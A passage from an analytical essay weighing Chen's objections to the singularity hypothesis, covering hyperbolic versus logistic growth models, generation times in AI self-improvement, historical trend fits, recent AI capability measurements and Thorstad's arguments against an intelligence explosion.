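Ord does not discuss Chen's trilemma, but his explanation of why modellers use such equations works as a reply to the first horn. He is not sure that any modeller believes capability will really become infinite. They use a hyperbola because it may fit a substantial part of the rise better than an equally simple curve, and may explain why the rise is speeding up. If capability levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities. Ord compares this with biologists' use of an exponential to describe a population's early growth, even though they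 know that overcrowding will eventually stop it.

He then shows that capability can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. If dA/dt = f(A), capability at level A takes roughly 1/f(A) to rise by one unit. Adding up these times over all levels gives the time needed to reach infinity. With f(A) = 0.1A² and a start at 1, the total is ten years. With f(A) = A log A, the total grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. Yet the growth is doubly exponential, meaning the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially.

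For example, let A start at 2 and grow at the rate 0.1 × A log A a year, using natural logarithms. It reaches about 6.6 after ten years, 168 after 20 and 1.1 million after 30. If it had kept growing at its initial rate of about 7 percent a year, it would have reached 4, 8 and 16. Ord thinks an equation of this form is plausible if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grows, because they can draw on one another's work. He admits that the equation lies in a narrow zone, and that duplicated effort or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth out of it.

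Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred the same form. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil considered it more plausible than an exponent above 1 because it avoids the infinity. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the word "singularity", had therefore rejected the literal version 20 years before Chen's paper. Chen acknowledges that Kurzweil describes growth as finite, but accuses him of unknowingly relying on a hyperbolic curve elsewhere. If Chen is right, this undermines Kurzweil's historical curve, but Kurzweil's stated view is still that growth is finite.

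### Generation time

The equations so far treat self-improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain feeding back at once. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and including it changes the conditions for reaching an infinity.

If each generation in the earlier example with p = 2 lasts a year, A increases by 0.1A² at the end of every year. At year 10, when the continuous curve becomes infinite, A has reached only about 6. It is 398 in year 14, about 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16. It never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The explosion still happens, about five years later than in the continuous model.

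Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... does, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. If the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows slowly but without limit, so capability stays finite at every finite date even if each generation multiplies it by 2^A, which is extremely fast growth. But if the generation times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 for the nth generation, capability can become infinite at a finite date even though the gains dwindle as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

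Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. They add a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, and prove that any such delay, however short, prevents the infinity in their model. Capability instead grows doubly exponentially.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but he expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades. He therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default for an intelligence explosion.

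Ord gives P2 more support than Chen does. Chen relies on an analogy with physics, whereas Ord identifies the condition that a literal singularity would have to meet and gives a reason to think it won't be met. But Ord's argument also shows that accepting P2 weakens the thesis very little. The next table shows how long the 49 generations would take under four schedules, assuming Chalmers's gains of 10 percent a generation.

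| Length of each generation | Infinity? | Time to 100 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, then half as long each time | Yes, at year 4 | Just under 4 years |
| The same, but never less than one month | No | 7.5 years |
| Two years divided by the generation number | No | 9 years |
| Always two years | No | 98 years |

Only the first schedule produces an infinity, and physics rules it out. The second and third are explosions by any ordinary standard, but a critic could fairly say that the fourth, a century of steady growth, is not. Choosing between nine years and 98 requires knowing how far generation times can fall, which the artefact argument does not help determine.

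Ord sketches how an explosion with a minimum generation time might go. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, which eventually levels off at a ceiling. A hyperbola might describe the second phase well and then fail completely. Ord also warns that the lack of an infinity doesn't make the process safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

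### Who still needs the infinity

Chen anticipates the objection that hardly anyone believes in a literal singularity. He says his argument requires only that some singularitarians tend to confuse the technological singularity with a mathematical one. He sees this tendency in Solomonoff and the young Yudkowsky, to a lesser extent in Good and Chalmers, and in Kurzweil despite his intentions.

The evidence for this is uneven. Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the speed explosion counts down through ever shorter intervals to the word "Singularity", though he has since marked the piece obsolete. Good claims only that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". Current researchers are explicit about the point. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, uses an equation that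 can reach infinity. According to Li and colleagues, the paper treats the infinity as the point where its model breaks down, not as a prediction. Chen says physicists treat the centre of a black hole the same way. Even if some people are confused, that is a reason to correct them rather than to reject a claim that others state clearly.

The first horn does count against anyone who treats the date of the infinity as a forecast. In the example with p = 2, introducing one-year generations moved the steep part of the rise from year 10 to year 15. Li and colleagues show that the date also depends on chance. In their model, improvements arrive at random, more often as capability grows. With one set of illustrative values, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If progress comes in tenfold jumps instead, the average time is about 25 months, and the middle 90 percent of outcomes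 range from 7 to 57 months. They stress that these are not forecasts, and suggest that plans based on the model should follow the current doubling time rather than a calendar date.

An infinity on a graph can also come from the choice of scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If someone measures skill as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same steady progress goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity. It can be possible, since a program can play a simple enough game perfectly. But it would not be an explosion, so finding such a curve in the data would not support the singularitarian's view.

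The idea of infinity can survive as the assumption that an explosion would end in a perfect mind. Ord notes that people sometimes assume the process would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. A system that ran out of useful training data, or reached the limits of neural networks, could be far more capable than any person and still make mistakes, need experiments to learn new facts, and fail to predict chaotic systems. Explosions with different starting points might also end at different levels of ability. A defender who gives up the infinity has to give up these assumptions too, and argue separately for whatever level they expect machines to reach.

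## Second horn: the singularity as a continued trend

A singularitarian who gives up the infinity can still expect technology to transform civilization within decades, and usually defends that forecast by pointing to a trend. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by advocates and critics, set out the reasoning as the Argument from Acceleration:

1. The history of technology shows that progress has long been accelerating.
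2. There are good reasons to think that the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, our technology will become so powerful that it radically transforms our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation is likely.

Chen argues that no natural process stays exponential indefinitely, and that line 2 must be false if technology follows a logistic curve. But line 2 only requires several decades of growth. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33,000-fold in three decades. Line 2 can still be true if the curve levels off at a million times today's value, but not if it levels off at ten times. Both Chen and defenders of line 2 therefore need evidence about how high the ceiling is.

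### Moore's law and its relatives

The best-known evidence for line 1 is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Under the revised law, if a chip made in year y₀ has n₀ transistors, a chip made in year y will have n₀ × 2^((y − y₀)/2).

The prediction has held up well. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Applied to the 1972 figure, the formula predicts 117 billion for 2022.

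Singularitarians also cite the falling price of computing and computer memory. Kurzweil prefers to measure calculations per second per dollar, because that figure doesn't depend on any one kind of hardware. In his contribution to the collection, he says it has grown at least exponentially for well over a century, through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He adds that software has improved too, citing the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 in that speedup, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

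None of these curves measures intelligence, which is a problem for line 3. The Global Priorities Institute points out that computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. It cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess ratings, for instance, a fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Still, someone who extends Moore's law to 2050 has predicted only the number of transistors, and needs a further argument about what machines will be able to do with them.

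### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Chen defends P3 by pointing out that such data fit logistic growth as well as exponential growth, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and would reach E at some later time under pure exponential growth. Under logistic growth with a ceiling of 1,000, its value at that time would be 1,000E/(999 + E).

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
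|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 9,901 |

When the exponential curve reaches 50, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is at about 47.7. If the quantity doubles every two years, the logistic curve is about seven weeks behind after more than 11 years of growth. Few records of technological progress are accurate enough to show this difference.

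This establishes P3 for anyone whose only evidence is an exponential trend. But a defender can use the same table against a confident forecast of slowdown, because data that don't show whether growth is exponential or logistic also don't show whether a logistic curve would level off at 1,000 or 1,000,000. Chen's stronger claim, that the singularitarian is probably wrong, therefore needs support from outside the data, which he seeks in a natural law of logistic growth.

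### Modis's law and his ceilings

Chen takes this law from the physicist Theodore Modis, who wrote *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* for the 2012 collection. Modis states that a quantity grows at a rate proportional to both the growth it has already achieved and the growth that remains. This gives dX/dt = cX(M − X), where X is the quantity and M is its ceiling. He applies the rule to rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics, rumours and the sales of new products.

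Modis also tries to calculate how much growth is left. A logistic curve falls visibly below the matching exponential, by about 15 percent, when it reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. He argues that a technology beginning to have a serious impact on society can't be much further along than this, because its growth still looks exponential. He says it can't be much less advanced either, because a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its final growth can easily be cut short, like a seedling that a rabbit might eat. He concludes from this and three historical examples that the ceiling is between about 7 and 14 times the level at which the impact begins.

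The first half of this argument gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If growth still looks exponential, the ceiling is probably at least seven times the present level, but it could be a million times. The maximum depends entirely on the seedling comparison, and computers are a counterexample. Chips in 2002 had roughly a thousandth as many transistors as the best chips in 2022, yet computers had already changed offices, banks and laboratories worldwide.

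Modis's more specific forecast about Moore's law turned out to be too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors to double at most three more times. His latest example, Intel's Poulson chip, had about 3.1 billion, which implies a limit of about 25 billion. Ten years later the record was 114 billion. The comparison is rough, because the record chip came from another company and joined two pieces of silicon, but a limit that engineers can avoid by joining chips together does little to constrain computing.

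His logistic fits to world population show how much the choice of data matters. Figures from 1900 to 2009 fit a curve that levels off during this century. Figures going back to the time of Christ fit one with a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached around 2700. Modis puts the uncertainty on the second ceiling at up to 75 percent and suggests that further waves of growth could follow the present one, but the two ceilings still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

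Chen acknowledges that such forecasts often fail, but he maintains that the failures don't refute the law. He blames poor data, bad choices by forecasters, and fitting programs that tend to set the ceiling too low. But if growth past a predicted ceiling only ever means that somebody put the ceiling in the wrong place, the law implies only that growth will stop eventually, which most singularitarians already accept.

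### Dates from the distant past

Some writers have tried to extend the argument beyond computing to the whole history of life and civilization. The idea is older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

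Kurzweil's book contains a modern version, a chart of turning points that come ever closer together. He thought it showed exponential growth. *The 21st Century Singularity* argues that a hyperbolic curve fits best, with a mathematical singularity in 2029, whereas Kurzweil's date was 2045. In his slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, the historian Andrey Korotayev (2017) calculates that the number of turning points per year is about 2.05/x^1.003, where x is the number of years left before 2029. By this equation, the interval between turning points would have been about 49 years in 1929 and would be about a year and a half in 2026.

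The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a similar series, running from the origin of life to the information revolution. Its best-fitting curve has a singularity in 2027. The near agreement is less impressive because Korotayev also lists a "Panov–Diakonov" singularity dated to 2004.

These dates are suspect because people remember recent events better and may judge them more important, so a list of turning points could easily thin out toward the past even if history isn't accelerating. Suppose somebody lists important events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the frequency of events follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity today. A similar list made in 1900 would have put the infinity around 1900. Modis raises this suspicion about his own list of 28 milestones, which he distilled from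 302 entries in various timelines. He admits that he supplied the dates for one of those timelines himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was a biology professor's class assignment.

The close fit to the data doesn't help much either. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.9989, where 1 would be perfect, but the series covers about ten billion years. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2045 changes the time between it and an event 10,000 years ago by less than 0.2 percent, so only the last few events are useful for choosing between the two dates.

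Modis's list did produce one informative test. He fitted two curves to the amount of change that each milestone brought. On the first, the next milestones would arrive in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. On the second, which is logistic, they would arrive in 2033 and 2078. The first forecast failed, because there were not five events on the scale of the Internet or nuclear energy between 2009 and 2021. That curve is exponential, as Modis calls it, only when change is plotted by milestone. In calendar time each interval is about half as long as the one before, so the growth is hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's series. The failure is therefore evidence against a literal singularity in the early 2020s, but not against ordinary exponential growth. The logistic forecast is hard to assess before 2033, though someone who counts capable chatbots as a milestone would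 say that its first date was too late.

### The population equation

World population makes a better test, because nobody has to decide which people are important enough to count. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in *Science* that fitted the previous two thousand years of population estimates:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. It reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev (2022) sets this equation beside Panov's, which has almost the same form, with 2027 as the date and an exponent of 1.01.

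As of early October 2026, von Foerster's date is five weeks away. The table compares the population figures from his equation with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Equation | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

The population ran slightly ahead of the equation until the mid-1990s, then fell far behind it. The growth rate had diverged much earlier. The equation requires annual growth to rise from about 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. In its 2024 projections, the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

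This is the best historical case for Chen's second horn. A trend that had lasted for two thousand years broke within a decade of its discovery, and for another 30 years anyone who looked only at the totals could have missed the break. But the mechanism was different from the one Chen gives for logistic growth, in which limited food and resources force a population to slow down. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have more children. Growth slowed long before food ran out, and calculating the Earth's carrying capacity would not have revealed why.

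Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, interprets the singularity dates as signs of an inflection point, after which global evolution will gradually slow down. He sees no reason to expect, as Kurzweil does, that technology will accelerate by many orders of magnitude.

He may be right, but the fitted curves can't show it. A hyperbola has no meaningful value after its singularity, so it gives no information about what happens next. It also doesn't indicate when growth will leave the curve. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* asks what determines how close a system gets to the singularity date before it slows down. This matters because, on Korotayev's fit to Kurzweil's chart, turning points come ten times as often ten years before the date as a hundred years before it. World population left its curve decades before its singularity date. To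 show that technology will do the same, Korotayev would need measurements of technology like the UN's measurements of population.

### Stacked curves and the charge of exceptionalism

Kurzweil replied in the 2012 collection that Modis had ignored what Kurzweil's book says about S-curves. He agrees that every individual technology levels off, but argues that another then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so a series of S-curves can produce exponential growth overall.

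The arithmetic of this reply is sound. Suppose each technology levels off at ten times the performance of its predecessor. If a successor matures every six or seven years, overall performance doubles about every two years, even though no single technology grows for long. Growth pauses if a successor comes late and stops if none comes. Kurzweil's forecast therefore assumes that new technologies will keep arriving, and his evidence is that they have done so through the five kinds of computing hardware he counts.

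Modis's own example of American oil shows this. The country's cumulative production looked exponential until about 1951 and then followed a logistic curve. Yearly output fell for most of the period from 1970 to 2008, consistent with the curve. Then drillers began using hydraulic fracturing on a large scale, and output more than doubled to record levels. Someone who had extended the old curve would have badly underestimated American production, though the amount of oil underground is still finite.

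Modis replies that stacked curves form part of a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Kurzweil accepts an ultimate limit but calculates from the physics of computation that performance could still improve by a factor of trillions. They again disagree about how high the limit is. If performance doubles every two years, a 14-fold improvement takes less than eight years and a trillionfold improvement takes about 80. Only the second leaves room for the several decades in line 2, though engineers may stop well short of what physics allows.

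Even a fairly low ceiling on growth might be high enough for superhuman intelligence. In a short comment on Modis's essay, Vinge says the critical question is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. Modis's estimate would be compatible with the singularity Vinge expects if ten times today's computing power were sufficient, but decades of further growth might not be enough if it took a billion times as much.

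Kurzweil also questions whether the law applies. He says S-curves are typical of a species of fixed complexity that competes for finite resources in a niche. Rabbits can't redesign themselves to eat something other than grass, but engineers who run into a limit can switch to a different material or design.

Chen anticipates this sort of reply and calls it "unjustified technological exceptionalism". In his view, logistic growth has governed the evolution of complexity throughout the universe, and technology is part of that evolution, so we should expect technology to follow the same law unless someone shows otherwise.

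The universal law is not secure enough to support this otherwise good argument. Chen's evidence for the law is Modis's series of milestones, which by his own account fits both an exponential and a logistic curve. If that makes the singularitarian's hypothesis underdetermined, it makes the universal law underdetermined too. The series also can't measure how fast complexity has grown unless its entries are comparable, and *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* notes that complexity has no settled definition or measure.

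A defender also doesn't have to treat technology as an exception, because new designs sometimes let natural processes escape old limits too. Plants that evolved to live on land, for example, were no longer restricted to the space available in water. The defender can hold that every process levels off in a fixed environment, but that evolution and engineering both sometimes change the environment. Chen could reply that such changes must eventually run out, which is plausible but again leaves open when they will.

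Resource limits are a more promising way to estimate a ceiling, because they give a reason for putting it at a particular level. Chen cites *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model to simulate how population, industry, food production and pollution would develop with finite resources. A similar study of AI would have to estimate how much electricity, money and chip-making capacity the world can supply, and how much AI capability those resources would produce. Chen mainly uses the 1972 study to warn that belief in endless growth could be harmful. That warning is a reason to be careful with resources, but it doesn't show where technological progress will stop.

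### The slowdown hypothesis

Chen's last objection under this horn concerns AI itself. In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, another essay in the 2012 collection, the cognitive scientists Plebe and Perconti argue that progress towards human-like intelligence slows because each success reveals new problems. When neuroscientists discovered in 1959 how certain cells in the visual cortex respond to simple patterns, artificial vision seemed within reach. Later research showed that these cells do only a small and relatively easy part of visual processing.

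They express this with a measure of distance, Δ. Take a set P of processes that contribute to intelligence, and give a system a score b between 0 and 1 on each, where 1 is fully intelligent performance. Then

Δ = Σ(1 − b), summed over all the processes in P.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 at recognizing faces and 0.8 at translation, so Δ is 0.3. Researchers then discover that intelligence also requires planning, understanding jokes and reading emotions. The system scores 0 on all three, so Δ rises to 3.3.

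In Plebe and Perconti's model, performance on each known process improves steadily, but after some years of research many processes lead to new ones. With one set of illustrative values, in which this happens about every five years, Δ grows without limit. Plebe and Perconti also try a more optimistic version, in which later discoveries matter less and become rarer. Δ then stays around 1 for a century instead of falling to zero.

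But the system in the example got no worse when Δ rose. Researchers had only learned more about what it couldn't do. If P contained every process that intelligence requires, including those not yet discovered, steady improvement would make Δ fall. Plebe and Perconti are aware that Δ is relative to the known processes. Chen repeats the point, yet concludes that the hypothesis helps to refute the Argument from Acceleration. The model supports only the weaker claim that researchers tend to underestimate the distance left to cover, which is a fair criticism of early AI forecasts.

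The model also assumes that each process needs its own line of research. Plebe and Perconti allow that a new approach may occasionally help with many problems at once, as neural networks did, but they leave this effect out of their equations, and it turned out to matter a great deal. They observed that in the 20 years since a 1990 neural network learned some grammar from a vocabulary of a few words, no other model had matched its results. Today's language models, which descend from the same general approach, translate, write programs and answer questions in many fields after training on one broad body of text.

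In a reply printed with the essay, Yudkowsky compares the model with evolution. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, he argues, the step from early hominids to modern humans should have taken far longer than the step from the first brains to early hominids, but it took much less time. The comparison calls for caution because evolution doesn't aim at intelligence and the size of those two steps is a matter of judgment. It still counts against the idea that progress towards intelligence must slow down wherever it occurs. Yudkowsky's other objection, that the model omits the effect of AIs improving AIs, belongs to the argument from self-improvement, which doesn't depend on extending a trend.

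### What recent AI trends add

Critics continue to find signs that AI progress is levelling off. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that progress has been smooth, with no sign of the acceleration that an intelligence explosion would bring. He also claims that returns are diminishing. The yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

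El Louadi's evidence is weaker than it looks. He calculated the line that represents smooth progress in his main graph, rather than plotting test results. To do so, he combined the growth of computing power with a known formula for how computing power reduces a model's errors. Both inputs are smooth, so the result was bound to be smooth too. Scores on MMLU also can't exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as systems approach full marks, whether or not their abilities are levelling off.

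Measures with a higher ceiling show a different pattern. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later reduced its estimates for recent systems by up to 20 percent, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute calculated a longer doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for a stricter success rate.

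Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many AI tests into a single index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In its figures up to September 2026, the best score rose 14 points a year from September 2024.

These figures count against the claim that AI has already begun to level off. They also give little support to hyperbolic growth, in which the pace should have kept increasing. Epoch's index looks more like a single change to a faster but steady rate. Neither measure can locate a ceiling, because a curve that will level off at a thousand times today's value looks exponential now, as the logistic table illustrates. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so if its chart flattened there, the cause might be the test and not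 the systems.

El Louadi's spending figures do raise a problem for anyone who simply extends these trend lines. Companies have paid for much of the recent progress by rapidly increasing investment, but investment can't outgrow the world economy indefinitely. When its growth slows, progress should slow too, unless cheaper chips, better algorithms or research by AI systems make up the difference.

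## The case for self-improvement that does not extrapolate a trend

Chen writes that if the Argument from Acceleration fails, it is hard to imagine an equally influential argument to replace it. The obvious reply, which nobody seems to have made to Chen in print, is that singularitarians already have one. Good argued from machines that design better machines, without mentioning a trend. Thorstad, who rejects Good's conclusion, calls this perhaps the best-known form of the singularity hypothesis and counts Solomonoff, Chalmers and Bostrom among its defenders. Researchers still cite Good. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites both his essay and a March 2026 *Science* article entitled "Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion".

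The two arguments depend on different evidence. Suppose computing stopped improving for 20 years, and then someone built a machine that was better at AI research than any person. The Argument from Acceleration would have failed, but Good's argument would apply from that day on. Suppose instead that technology improved exponentially for another 30 years while people did all the designing. That would support the Argument from Acceleration, but Good's would still be untested. Chen's point that an exponential curve may turn out to be logistic is therefore an objection to the Argument from Acceleration, not to Good's.

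This reply leaves the "soon" in S1 unsupported, because Good's argument doesn't establish when the first such machine will arrive. Chalmers supports a much looser "before long" with arguments from brain emulation and evolution, so he doesn't need a trend. A singularitarian who expects the machine within 20 years usually relies on one, and Chen's objection then applies to that part of the case. The reply also leaves open whether the loop would continue once it started.

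### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues by induction that it would. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its maker AI₀. He takes the difference in intelligence between them as a minimum step and requires every later machine in the series to exceed its maker by at least that much. Slightly simplified, Chalmers then reasons as follows:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, it will create an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
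3. If the series continues indefinitely, it will include AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

The minimum step secures line 3, because gains of at least a fixed size must eventually add up to any level. But it makes line 2 harder to defend, because each machine must design a successor that is better by at least that step, not just slightly better. The proportionality thesis is meant to guarantee this. If a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker is also at least 10 percent better at designing intelligent machines, its successor should be at least another 10 percent more intelligent.

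A simple model shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. Suppose the cleverest human has intelligence 1 and a system of intelligence I can design one of intelligence 1.1 × I^a. If a is 1, the thesis holds exactly and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. If a is 0.95, a 1 percent increase in a system's intelligence raises the intelligence of the system it can design by only about 0.95 percent.

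| a | Level that the series approaches | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 49 |
| 0.99 | about 13,800 | 66 |
| 0.98 | 117 | 168 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | never |

So the thesis doesn't have to be exactly true. If a is 0.99, the machines still become thousands of times more intelligent than any person. But if a is 0.95, they stop below seven times the human level, and nobody can measure a nearly that accurately. The model also doesn't specify how long a generation takes.

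### What Thorstad takes the hypothesis to be

Thorstad objects to the loop itself, so his objections test Good's argument better than Chen's second horn does. He follows Eden and colleagues in treating a singularity hypothesis as a claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. For him, that quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI agents. Earlier critics had mostly attacked the concept of general intelligence or denied that machines would soon reach the human level. For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts the concept and assumes that machines will soon reach that level. He questions only whether their intelligence would then grow as the hypothesis claims.

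Thorstad notes that "accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that rises from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 makes larger absolute gains each time, but its relative growth rate stays the same. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense. Thorstad counts sustained exponential growth as one form of the hypothesis, though he thinks it is often too slow to be called an "explosion". At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. He says most authors have faster growth in mind, usually hyperbolic, and that Bostrom considers it highly likely that the final rise to superintelligence will take between minutes and a few years.

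The growth also has to last, so a short burst of progress wouldn't qualify, however fast it was. Thorstad cites the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. Thorstad describes the end point as a world whose future such machines firmly control.

### Five reasons to expect the loop to slow down

Thorstad begins by calling the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, and says that only strong evidence could make it credible. How low the prior should be depends on what we compare the hypothesis to. Very few things have kept growing quickly through ten doublings, which is what a thousandfold rise requires, but the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about 25 times between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad has a good answer, which is that transistors aren't intelligence, but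 this is also one of his other objections, and he can't count it both there and as a reason for a low prior.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are soon caught and each of the rest takes more work. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Research productivity in chip-making fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that using machines as the researchers wouldn't solve this, because the remaining ideas are hard to find no matter who looks for them.

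These examples show that research gets harder, but not that progress slows down. Transistor counts kept doubling because companies put ever more people and money into the work. If the doublings came every two years, each one took roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. If AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of their performance also doubled the amount of research they could do, the next doubling would need 14 percent more work from a workforce twice the size. It would therefore take about 57 percent as long. Human engineers didn't have this advantage because better chips didn't increase their number.

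The real figures for AI may be far less favourable, and researchers have tried to estimate them. But the argument depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research, which can't be determined from a list of fields where research has become harder. Thorstad himself acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity.

Thorstad's third reason is that bottlenecks limit progress, whereas the imaginary workforce never had to wait for anything. He takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. More generally, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. With f at 0.9, making the improvable part 10 times as fast makes the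 whole about 5.3 times as fast, and making it 1,000 times as fast makes the whole only 9.9 times as fast. Thorstad expects many of the bottlenecks to come from hardware, since somebody has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power.

The bottleneck argument is Thorstad's best against an explosion that takes days, but it is less effective against one that takes years. His discussion of bottlenecks says that they will slow self-improvement, while his summary says that a single one would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". The arithmetic supports only the claim that they slow it. If a tenth of research can't be sped up, the whole can still go up to ten times faster, which is the decade of progress per year that Ord warned about. That tenth may not stay slow either, because machines that have finished speeding up everything else can then work on it.

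The fourth reason is physical constraints, and Thorstad uses Moore's law as a warning. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He says that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has. These are limits on one way of making chips. They are a strong objection to the view that hardware will drive the explosion, but a much weaker one to Forethought's software intelligence explosion, in which the machines improve their programs on the chips they already have. Software must have limits too, but the limits on chips don't show where those are.

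Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that engineers have improved. He cites chess, weather prediction and similar tasks, in which exponentially better hardware brought only linear gains. He adds that deep learning follows scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to its size, training data and computing power, and that the leading versions don't predict even the proportional gains that Chalmers needs. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow much faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth requires it to grow faster still.

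Thorstad invites critics of these measures to suggest better ones, and says that nobody has found a plausible measure that keeps rising exponentially. METR's task lengths, which have doubled every few months, are now a candidate. He could fairly reply that a system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent. But then his objection depends on a scale of intelligence that neither side has, and chess ratings are no closer to being one than task lengths are. The results he cites also describe what happens when programs get more computing power. A self-improving system would look for better algorithms too, and the record there is more encouraging. Better algorithms produced a 43,000-fold gain in Grötschel's planning problem.

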